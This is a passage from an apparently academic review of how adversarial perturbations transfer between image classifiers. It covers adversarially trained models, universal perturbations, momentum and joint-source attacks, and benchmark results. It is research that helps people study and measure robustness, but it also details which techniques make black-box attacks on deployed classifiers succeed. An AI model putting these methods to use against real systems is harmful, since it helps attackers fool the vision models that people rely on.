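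*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) nevertheless bases a testing procedure on CKA. Cox and Bunzel suggest that a company attack its model from at least one source with a similarity above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35, because they assume dissimilar sources will expose different weaknesses. Using varied sources is sensible even if they are wrong about that. But they report no new transfer measurements, and the earlier results give little reason to expect that CKA scores can make such tests a reliable estimate of risk.

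CKA may be the wrong measure of similarity here, because it compares how two networks group unaltered photographs, while transfer depends on how they react to small changes. Wang and colleagues used a measure more closely related to the attack. For each colour value, they recorded whether the gradient was positive, negative or too small to matter, and compared these maps between networks. The similarity was near zero for every pair of undefended classifiers. That agrees with the 2.8%, but a score near zero does not rule out transfer. The gradients that Liu and colleagues compared were almost as unrelated, yet large changes still transferred between those networks at least 61% of the time.

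## Adversarially trained classifiers as sources and targets

Undefended networks react to small changes in largely unrelated ways, but adversarial training makes networks more alike. At each training step, the software attacks the network in its current state, then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that the attacked images get their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

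The inner part of the adversarial training objective is the usual attack, which finds a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, and the outer part is ordinary training. The training budget $\epsilon$ can differ greatly from the budget of a later attack, which partly explains why studies of defended source models disagree.

### Resistance and mismatch

A defended target resists most changes of the size used in its training, whatever their direction. The changes that do fool it also differ from those that fool an undefended network, so an attack on an undefended source seldom finds them. Dividing the transfer rate by the target's white-box success gives a normalised rate, which separates the two effects:

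$$\text{transfer rate} = \text{white-box success on the target} \times \text{normalised rate}$$

The first factor reflects the target's resistance, and the second reflects the mismatch between the two models' weaknesses.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard of that name, lists the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. A direct attack therefore fools the network on about 49% of the images it classifies correctly when clean. The transfer rates below come from tests by Mądry and colleagues on their wide adversarially trained network.

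| Source of the PGD images | Transfer rate | White-box success on the target | Normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended wide network | 1.5% | 49% | 3% |
| Separately trained defended copy | 26% | 49% | 53% |

Nearly all adversarial images transferred between two undefended copies of the wide network. The target's resistance alone would have cut that to about 49%, and the mismatch between the two kinds of network cut it further to 1.5%. This calculation is rough because it combines PGD with AutoAttack and uses two slightly different training runs, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap between 3% and 53%.

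Wang and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between an undefended and a defended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using PGD at 4/255. Adversarial images computed on the undefended network transferred to the defended one 0.4% of the time. Direct attacks on the defended network succeeded 32.2% of the time, and dividing by that figure gives a normalised transfer rate of 1.2%. In the opposite direction, the transfer rate was 5.6%, which normalising leaves unchanged because direct attacks on the undefended network always succeeded.

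The 0.4% is only two images out of 500, so the true normalised rate could be as high as about 4.5%. It is therefore uncertain whether transfer is much weaker in one direction after adjusting for the target's resistance. A shared architecture did not produce strong transfer in either direction. Six attacks designed to transfer did little better, with rates of 0.6% to 2.2% from the undefended to the defended network and 1.4% to 6.4% in the other direction.

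Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 attacks on defended ImageNet models, also at 4/255, and found a similarly large drop in success. Some of these attacks only transfer finished images, while others also query the target. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on a model with a defence published in 2020. The defended ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested comes from the same 2020 work. If the two defended models resist direct attacks about equally well, the normalised rate for LGV is about 7%, and most of the drop again comes from mismatch.

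Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong, which probably raises their success rates a little. They conclude that a model's accuracy under AutoAttack is a good guide to how well it resists attackers who lack its parameters. They also report that the newest defences add little protection against such attackers. That may be because a defence has little room to improve when an attack already succeeds only 2% of the time.

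### Transfer between defended models

Wang and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained ImageNet models with different architectures and tested the adversarial images made against each model on the other three. The table gives the PGD transfer rate at 4/255, with the normalised rate in brackets.

| Source | Target ResNet-50 | Target ConvNeXt-B | Target ViT-B | Target Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
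| ResNet-50 | source | 1.4% (10%) | 8.4% (20%) | 3.6% (11%) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% (21%) | source | 7.4% (18%) | 5.0% (15%) |
| ViT-B | 7.4% (23%) | 1.6% (11%) | source | 5.4% (17%) |
| Swin-B | 7.0% (22%) | 2.2% (15%) | 13.6% (32%) | source |
| Direct attack on the target | 32.2% | 14.2% | 42.0% | 32.4% |

The transfer rate averages 5.8%, or 18% after normalising. Only the ResNet-50 row can be compared fairly with the undefended models, because the undefended test used only that source. Attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 transferred to the undefended versions of the other three architectures for 2.8% of images. The rate between the defended versions was 4.5%, or 14% after normalising. Adversarial training therefore raised the raw rate only slightly, but made the models' remaining weaknesses about five times as likely to be shared.

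The normalised rate depends on which direct attack is used in the denominator. OPS, an attack designed to transfer, had almost the same average transfer rate as PGD between these models, 5.9%. But it fooled the defended ResNet-50 only 13.4% of the time when attacking it directly. Dividing by OPS's white-box success therefore gives an average normalised rate of 48%, compared with 18% for PGD. To measure what two models share, the denominator should come from the strongest direct attack available. AutoAttack would usually fool the targets more often than ten-step PGD, so using it in the denominator would probably give somewhat lower normalised rates than those in the table.

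Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in similarity maps computed from the signs of the gradients. Similarity was positive for every pair of defended models but near zero for pairs that included an undefended model. In the defended models, most gradients were too small to matter, and the rest lay mainly on the object in the photograph. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial images transfer more easily from defended to undefended models than the other way. An attack on a defended model concentrates on the object, which undefended models also use, while an attack on an undefended model relies on many scattered details that defended models don't use.

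Croce and colleagues ran a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, using the defended models in RobustBench's public collection and several undefended networks, including VGG19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They attacked each network at 8/255 with ten-step PGD and with a single gradient step, then measured every other network's accuracy on the resulting images. PGD images transferred strongly between undefended networks. Each defended target was about equally vulnerable to images from any defended source, and slightly less vulnerable to images from undefended ones. For both attacks, transfer was weakest from defended sources to undefended targets.

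This ranking is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% that follows from the tests by Mądry and colleagues. Part of the conflict may come from how Croce and colleagues measured transfer. They compared accuracies after the attack, but the defended models had clean accuracies of only about 80% to 92%, compared with 93% to 95% for the undefended networks. An undefended target that lost ten points would end up at 83% to 85%, and a defended target that lost nothing could have the same accuracy. It is therefore hard to tell from the matrices whether transfer is weaker from defended to undefended models or in the opposite direction.

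Comparing different sources on the same target avoids this problem. Even then, "slightly less" seems too mild. Fenaux and colleagues found that AutoAttack images from the median defended source raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets about eight times as much as those from undefended sources. Djilani and colleagues found the same advantage on ImageNet, where robust sources raised success rates on robust targets by 6.49 points on average. Robust sources also raised the success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several sources and adjusts their weights by querying the target, from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models.

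An attack's settings can also carry over from one defended model to another. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, a program that chooses which attacks to combine and how many steps to give each. AutoAE chose its combinations using two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. These combinations then matched or beat AutoAttack and another automatic method on all but one of 45 leading defended models, including some trained on other datasets. But AutoAE computed new images on each model with full access to its parameters, so this result doesn't show whether images made on one model would fool another.

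Wang and colleagues found much higher transfer between purifiers, defences that clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. They placed eight purifiers, from simple blurring to diffusion models, in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. PGD images computed on the ResNet-50 alone fooled the eight systems 16% of the time on average, while images computed through a ninth purifier fooled them 79% of the time. But the attacker had full access to the ResNet-50 inside every target, so this was not transfer between separately trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues point out that sharing the classifier does not guarantee success, because images computed through a simple blur seldom fooled most of the diffusion purifiers. The attack may still have depended on the shared classifier.

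### Defended sources against undefended targets

In all the studies, images from defended sources transferred better to defended targets than images from undefended sources did. For undefended targets, Fenaux and colleagues found that images from defended sources transferred much worse, whereas two other studies found that they transferred better.

One of these, *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer test used both versions of four small architectures as sources and of eight larger ones as targets, with 2,000 validation images. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, had a budget of 16/255. It averages the gradients over 20 versions of the image, from almost black to full brightness, and adds momentum. The researchers built the rescaling of colour values into every model that lacked it, so that the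 budget was equivalent across models. This avoided the kind of error that caused Lindqvist's false rates of 100%.

The paper reports the targets' accuracy after the attack. Because defended and undefended targets had different clean accuracies, the last column shows the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, which approximates the transfer rate.

| Sources | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Transfer rate |
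|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Defended | Undefended | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Undefended | Defended | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Defended | Defended | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The paper describes a "paradox" in which adversarial training makes models better sources of transferable attacks. Switching from an undefended to a defended source raised the transfer rate from 25% to 80% on defended targets, but only from 58% to 66% on undefended ones.

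The defended targets had little robustness to begin with. They were trained with a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the attack's 16/255, and a direct PGD attack at just 5/255 left them with 6% to 13% accuracy. White-box success at 16/255 must therefore be close to 100%, so normalising would barely change the 80% rate. Between the defended models of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the targets' robustness at 4/255 kept the raw rate to 5.8%, compared with a normalised rate of 18%.

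Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied how strongly the source was defended. Their sources were ten ResNet-50 networks with training budgets from 0 to 5, measured as the Euclidean length of the whole change. Their targeted attack had a budget of 16/255, ran for 300 steps, and used momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring to improve transfer. The table shows how often undefended targets gave the attacker's chosen label. Its averages cover ten targets: eight convolutional networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The logit loss directly raises the chosen label's logit.

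| Training budget of the source | Cross-entropy, average | Cross-entropy, DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy, ViT | Logit loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 10.3% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 35.0% |
| 0.1 | 43.9% | 78.8% | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 53.9% | 69.9% | 29.9% | 52.2% |

Attacks transferred far better from a slightly adversarially trained source than from an undefended one, and this advantage extended to transformers. But success fell again as the perturbation budget used to train the source rose above 1. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept increasing with the source's robustness.

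Springer and colleagues tested whether shared features could explain the peak. They altered one image until the source's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to a different image, then checked whether other networks also responded similarly to the two images. Across 9,900 pairs of ImageNet images, the other networks' responses were most similar when the source had received slight adversarial training. The researchers suggest that slight adversarial training makes a network rely on features that every undefended network also uses, while stronger training makes it ignore many of those features.

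These results may differ from those of Fenaux and colleagues because the studies differed in how strongly the sources were defended, the attack budget and the choice of targets.

**Degree of robustness.** To compare the studies, we can convert a training budget of $\epsilon$ per colour value into a maximum perturbation length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values. This is only a rough guide, because training against one kind of limit doesn't give the same protection against another.

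| Sources | Training budget | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful ImageNet sources of Springer and colleagues | 0.1 to 1 (length) | 0.1 to 1 |
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 2/255 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet model trained at RobustBench's budget | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 model trained at RobustBench's budget | 8/255 | 1.7 |

This difference alone could explain the conflict on CIFAR-10. In the feature test on that dataset, similarity peaked at training lengths of 0.03 to 0.05. At 0.5 and above, all ten other networks responded more like the undefended source than the defended one. A model trained at 8/255 is far beyond that point.

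On ImageNet, the degree of robustness explains less. At a training length of 3, eight of the 12 other networks had more in common with the defended source than with the undefended one, which fits the small advantage in *Defense That Attacks*. At a training length of 5, the two sources were about equal, with five networks having more in common with the defended source, six with the undefended one, and one showing no difference. These counts would predict roughly equal transfer from undefended sources and sources trained at 4/255, but Fenaux and colleagues found a large gap.

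**Attack budget.** Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet, and the other two studies used 16/255. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger budget increases transfer from defended sources much more than from undefended ones. At 4/255, images from the defended ResNet-50 fooled its undefended counterpart only 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, PGD images from a defended Swin-B fooled undefended ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B networks 68% to 79% of the time. The same increase raised the average transfer rate of images from the undefended ResNet-50 only from 2.8% to 6.2%.

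The two defended sources have different architectures, so the budget may not explain all of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues attacked four defended models at both budgets, which gives a cleaner comparison. The average transfer rate between these models rose from 5.8% at the smaller budget to 37.2% at the larger one, and the normalised rate rose from 18% to 43%. A likely reason is that attacks on defended models have to alter visible parts of the object, and a budget of 4/255 is seldom large enough. At that budget, PGD fooled the defended ResNet-50 it was attacking on only 32.2% of images, compared with 88.2% at the larger budget.

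**Choice of targets.** A defended source is least likely to outperform an undefended one when the target closely resembles the undefended source. In *Defense That Attacks*, the defended version of a source was more effective than the undefended version in 27 of the 32 pairs with an undefended target. The five exceptions included every pair of closely related models with the same basic design: DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and the small and large vision transformers. Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet targets probably included many models closely related to their sources. On CIFAR-10, the undefended sources fooled undefended targets about 96% of the time, so a defended source could hardly do better.

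At 4/255, the choice of targets can even change whether the defended ResNet-50 looks like a better or worse source. Its 5.6% is far below the 36% implied by the results of Fenaux and colleagues, but twice the 2.8% that Wang and colleagues found from the undefended ResNet-50 to other architectures. AutoAttack also leaves some images unaltered, which puts defended sources at a disadvantage, but the average over all nine attacks shows the same pattern.

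On ImageNet, the perturbation budget and the choice of targets probably explain most of the disagreement, while on CIFAR-10 the degree of robustness matters more. The ten ResNet-50 networks that Springer and colleagues used are public, so researchers could test this. They could run one attack on each network at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 against the same undefended targets, counting relatives of ResNet-50 separately. The results for slightly defended sources at 4/255 would be the most useful, because an attacker who must keep the changes small cannot rely on the advantage that Springer and colleagues measured at 16/255.

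## One perturbation for all images, and attacks designed to transfer

Slight adversarial training improves transfer by changing the source model. An attacker can also keep the same source model and change how the attack searches for a perturbation. PGD and AutoAttack compute a separate perturbation for each image, and they may transfer poorly because each perturbation fits its image too closely. If that is the reason, a single perturbation that works on thousands of images should also work on other networks.

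### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change $v$ that stays within a budget $\xi$ and alters a network's answer on most images:

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\big[\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the network gives to image $x$, and $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their label. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If an image $x_i$ keeps its label after the addition of $v$, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that takes it to the decision boundary. The algorithm adds this to $v$ and brings the result back within the budget:

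$$v \leftarrow P_\xi(v + \Delta v_i)$$

A correction for one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm makes several passes until $v$ changes enough labels.

The researchers used 10,000 training images to compute a universal perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10/255. They then tested each perturbation on all 50,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed.

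| Source | On the source | On the other five, lowest and highest | On the other five, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% and 71.8% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% and 74.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% and 46.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% and 73.1% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% and 73.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% and 50.5% | 47.1% |

On the source network, the fooling rate was at most about two points lower on new validation images than on the images used to compute the perturbation. Applying a perturbation to a different network lowered the fooling rate by 32 points on average, from 84% to 52%. The four transfer rates above 70% are all between similar networks, either the two large VGG networks or VGG-F and CaffeNet, which both resemble the early network AlexNet. The other 26 transfer rates average 49%.

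These figures don't show that universal perturbations transfer better than AutoAttack's images, for which the results of Fenaux and colleagues imply a rate of about 36% on ImageNet. The universal perturbations had a budget two and a half times as large and were tested on older networks, and their fooling rate includes changes to labels that were already wrong. Suppose a network labels 70% of clean images correctly and a perturbation changes half of all its labels. The share of correct labels that became wrong could be anywhere from 29% (20 of 70), if the perturbation changed every label that was already wrong, to 71% (50 of 70), if it changed none of them. A random perturbation also changes some labels, with a fooling rate of 8% to 10% according to Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

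Two other methods use the same budget but less information about how the source labels images. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) computes the perturbation without any images, using only a small held-out set to help decide when to stop. It starts from random noise and adjusts it until the network's convolutional layers respond to it as strongly as possible, on the theory that this drowns out whatever the photograph contains. Gupta and colleagues remove the network's non-linear parts, which reduces it to a single matrix, and read one perturbation per class directly from the weights, so the attacker has to know the class of each image.

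| Method | Average on the source | Average on other networks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 84% | 52% | 62% |
| Mopuri and Garg | 62% | 41% | 67% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 44% | 37% | 83% |

Methods that fit the source network less closely keep more of their effect on other networks, though they have less effect on the source. Subtracting nine points from every rate to allow for random changes lowers the shares to 58%, 61% and 78%, in the same order. The three studies used sets of networks that only partly overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive.

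### Three ways to avoid fitting one model

The plain iterated gradient sign attack follows the latest gradient at each step, so it can end in a small region where only the source model misclassifies the image, like the one Liu and colleagues mapped for VGG-16.

Momentum makes the path steadier. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replace the latest gradient with a running sum:

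$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(g(x_t), c)}{\|\nabla_x L(g(x_t), c)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mu = 1$ gives every earlier gradient full weight. Directions that recur along the path add up, while those that reverse from one point to the next cancel out. Dong and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that steady steps produce a larger total change within the same per-pixel budget, and larger changes may transfer better. The benefit of momentum is therefore not clear evidence about fitting.

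Some attacks randomly transform the image before each gradient calculation, for example by resizing it and padding the edges. A change that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the source model's filters loses its effect when the image shifts slightly, so the search favours changes that still work after the transformation. A related technique smooths the gradient to approximate its average over many shifted copies of the image.

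A joint attack averages the logits of several networks and attacks the result as if it were one network. Exploiting a weakness found in only one of them does little to change the average.

Dong and colleagues tested the joint attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models labelled correctly, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They attacked three undefended networks together and tried the altered images on a fourth. The table compares the joint attack with attacks on each of the three separately.

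| Target | Plain attack, one source at a time | Plain attack, three sources jointly | Joint attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 26.7% to 37.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 20.8% to 22.8% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.9% to 24.7% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 16.2% to 22.8% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

The attacks in the middle two columns differ only in the number of source models. Both use a separate perturbation for each image, with the same budget and number of steps. Both also fooled their own sources almost every time, so white-box strength cannot explain the gain either. Having a closely related model among the sources may have helped with the Inception targets, but all three sources for ResNet-152 come from the Inception family, and the joint attack still fooled ResNet-152 about twice as often as the best single-source attack did.

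A gain of this size would not by itself explain the thirteenfold gap on ImageNet between AutoAttack's 36% and the 2.8% for PGD from a single ResNet-50. But the gain could be larger at 4/255, where single-source rates are much lower.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Hundreds of papers have since proposed attacks designed to transfer, often testing them on different models and comparing them with different attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred of them under the same settings. (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* is by a different group.) The untargeted tests used 1,000 images, a maximum perturbation of 16/255 and ten steps, usually with ResNet-50 as the source model.

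The benchmark's published averages include the source model and five defences. The table below averages only the undefended targets: three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four models that the benchmark classes as transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated gradient sign | 29.3% | 12.3% |
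| With momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| With momentum, four convolutional sources jointly | sources | 54.4% |

MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high all around the image, so that a slightly different network should also be wrong there. OPS averages over many transformations and random perturbations. All the attacks in the table compute a separate change for each image. Almost all of them fooled ResNet-50 at least 99% of the time, but their transfer rates on the transformers range from 12% to 95%. Adding three more convolutional source networks to the momentum attack more than doubled its success on the transformers, none of which is closely related to those sources.

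The rates appear to include images that the targets mislabel even without an attack. For example, one adversarially trained target had an error rate of about 40% under every weak attack. Including these images raises all the rates but cannot explain the differences between attacks on the same target. The perturbation budget matters more. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, OPS succeeded only 14.3% of the time at 4/255, so the benchmark's highest rates apply to large perturbations.

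Several earlier claims of progress failed when the attacks were tested under common settings. Variance tuning, a 2021 refinement that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7% across all the benchmark's models. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it in the results table scored lower, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM. DEM, an attack that transforms the image by combining several random resizings, outscored seven of the 15 transformation attacks listed after it. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the earlier claims to papers that left out strong rivals or compared a transformation attack only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

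The comparison uses the same images, models and budget for every attack, but not the same amount of computation. Variance tuning needs many gradients per step, while AI-FGTM needs one, so a lower score does not always mean a worse method. The ranking also depends on the targets. Smoothing the gradient reduced the momentum attack's success from 34% to 31% on the undefended targets, but raised it from 13% to 32% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

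The benchmark did not include AutoAttack, which has only mild momentum. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, AutoAttack ranked seventh of nine attacks on undefended ImageNet targets.

### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted attacks are a harder test of transfer. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) compared iterative attacks with a generator, a network that takes a photograph and returns an altered version within the budget. They trained one generator for each of ten target classes, using 50,000 ordinary photographs and 1,300 of the target class. Training adjusted the generator until the source network responded to altered photographs as it did to real ones of the target class. The table shows how often each network gave the target label for nearly 50,000 validation images per target class, with a budget of 16/255.

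| Source | PGD on the source | PGD on other networks | Generator on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.7% | 0.2% to 0.3% | 27.2% to 45.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.4% | 1.0% to 1.8% | 56.8% to 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 0.9% to 1.9% | 78.2% to 81.6% |

Naseer and colleagues argue that iterative attacks rely on the source model's class boundaries, which differ between models, while their generator learns what the target class looks like in general. They may be right, but the result does not show that per-input perturbations in general transfer poorly, because the generator also produces a different perturbation for each image.

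Iterative attacks can also do far better than PGD did here. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) noted in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier studies had usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer. They ran theirs for up to 300 steps, with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. They also used the logit loss, which avoids the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy can produce. The targeted success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 29.3% after 20 steps to 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300.

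For the plain untargeted attack, by contrast, Dong and colleagues found that transfer fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Random resizing probably explains much of the difference. With resizing, each step uses a new version of the image, so extra steps require the perturbation to work on more versions instead of fitting it more closely to one.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the ten-class test against the generator. With ResNet-50 as the source, their attack reached 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and 72.5% on VGG-16, slightly below the generator's 79.6% and 78.6%. With four ResNets attacked jointly, it reached 99.4% and 97.7%, above the generator's 92.9% and 89.6%. Transfer to and from Inception v3 was still low in their main single-source tests, never exceeding 9.4% when it was the target or 5.3% when it was the source.

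This attack did worse in the 2026 benchmark, averaging only 15% on the seven undefended targets. The settings probably differed, though, because it produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 itself only 57% of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues had near-perfect white-box success. L2T, another iterative attack, learns which transformations to combine as it runs, and it averaged 78%. The best generator in the benchmark averaged 62%, and the one by Naseer and colleagues averaged 37%.

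### One image or one model

Perturbations transfer poorly mainly because they are fitted to one source model. Universal perturbations lose much of their effect on other networks even though they work on almost any image, while per-input perturbations transfer well when the search for them uses several models or random transformations. The joint attacks by Dong and colleagues best distinguish this explanation from fitting to a single image, because they still compute a perturbation for each image and change only the number of source models.

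The number of images may still matter indirectly. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) made targeted perturbations on DenseNet-121 and added each one to all the other images. In every case, perturbations made with momentum, resizing and smoothing produced the chosen label on more of those images than perturbations made without these techniques. So the techniques that help a perturbation fool other models also make it less specific to its image. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they ran their targeted attack on a uniform grey picture. On average, the resulting perturbation made VGG-16 give the chosen label to 65.9% of 1,000 photographs.

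Wei and colleagues conclude that more universal perturbations tend to transfer better, and they built an attack that has to work on random crops of an image as well as the whole image. In their own tests, it improved on earlier methods by 12%. In the benchmark, it succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16. The benchmark apparently left out the random resizing that Wei and colleagues had combined with the attack. Making a perturbation depend less on one part of an image evidently did not make it independent of the source model.

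A perturbation that must work on 10,000 images cannot exploit a quirk of the source model near just one of them, so using many images probably also limits overfitting to the source model. Measuring this effect would require comparing four attacks, covering each combination of one or many images with one or several source models, under the same perturbation budget, target models and measure of success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not compare their universal attack with a per-input one, and Dong and colleagues did not compare their attack on several source models with a universal one. Until someone tests all four, an attacker whose AutoAttack images fail to transfer has better evidence for adding source models than for giving up per-input perturbations.
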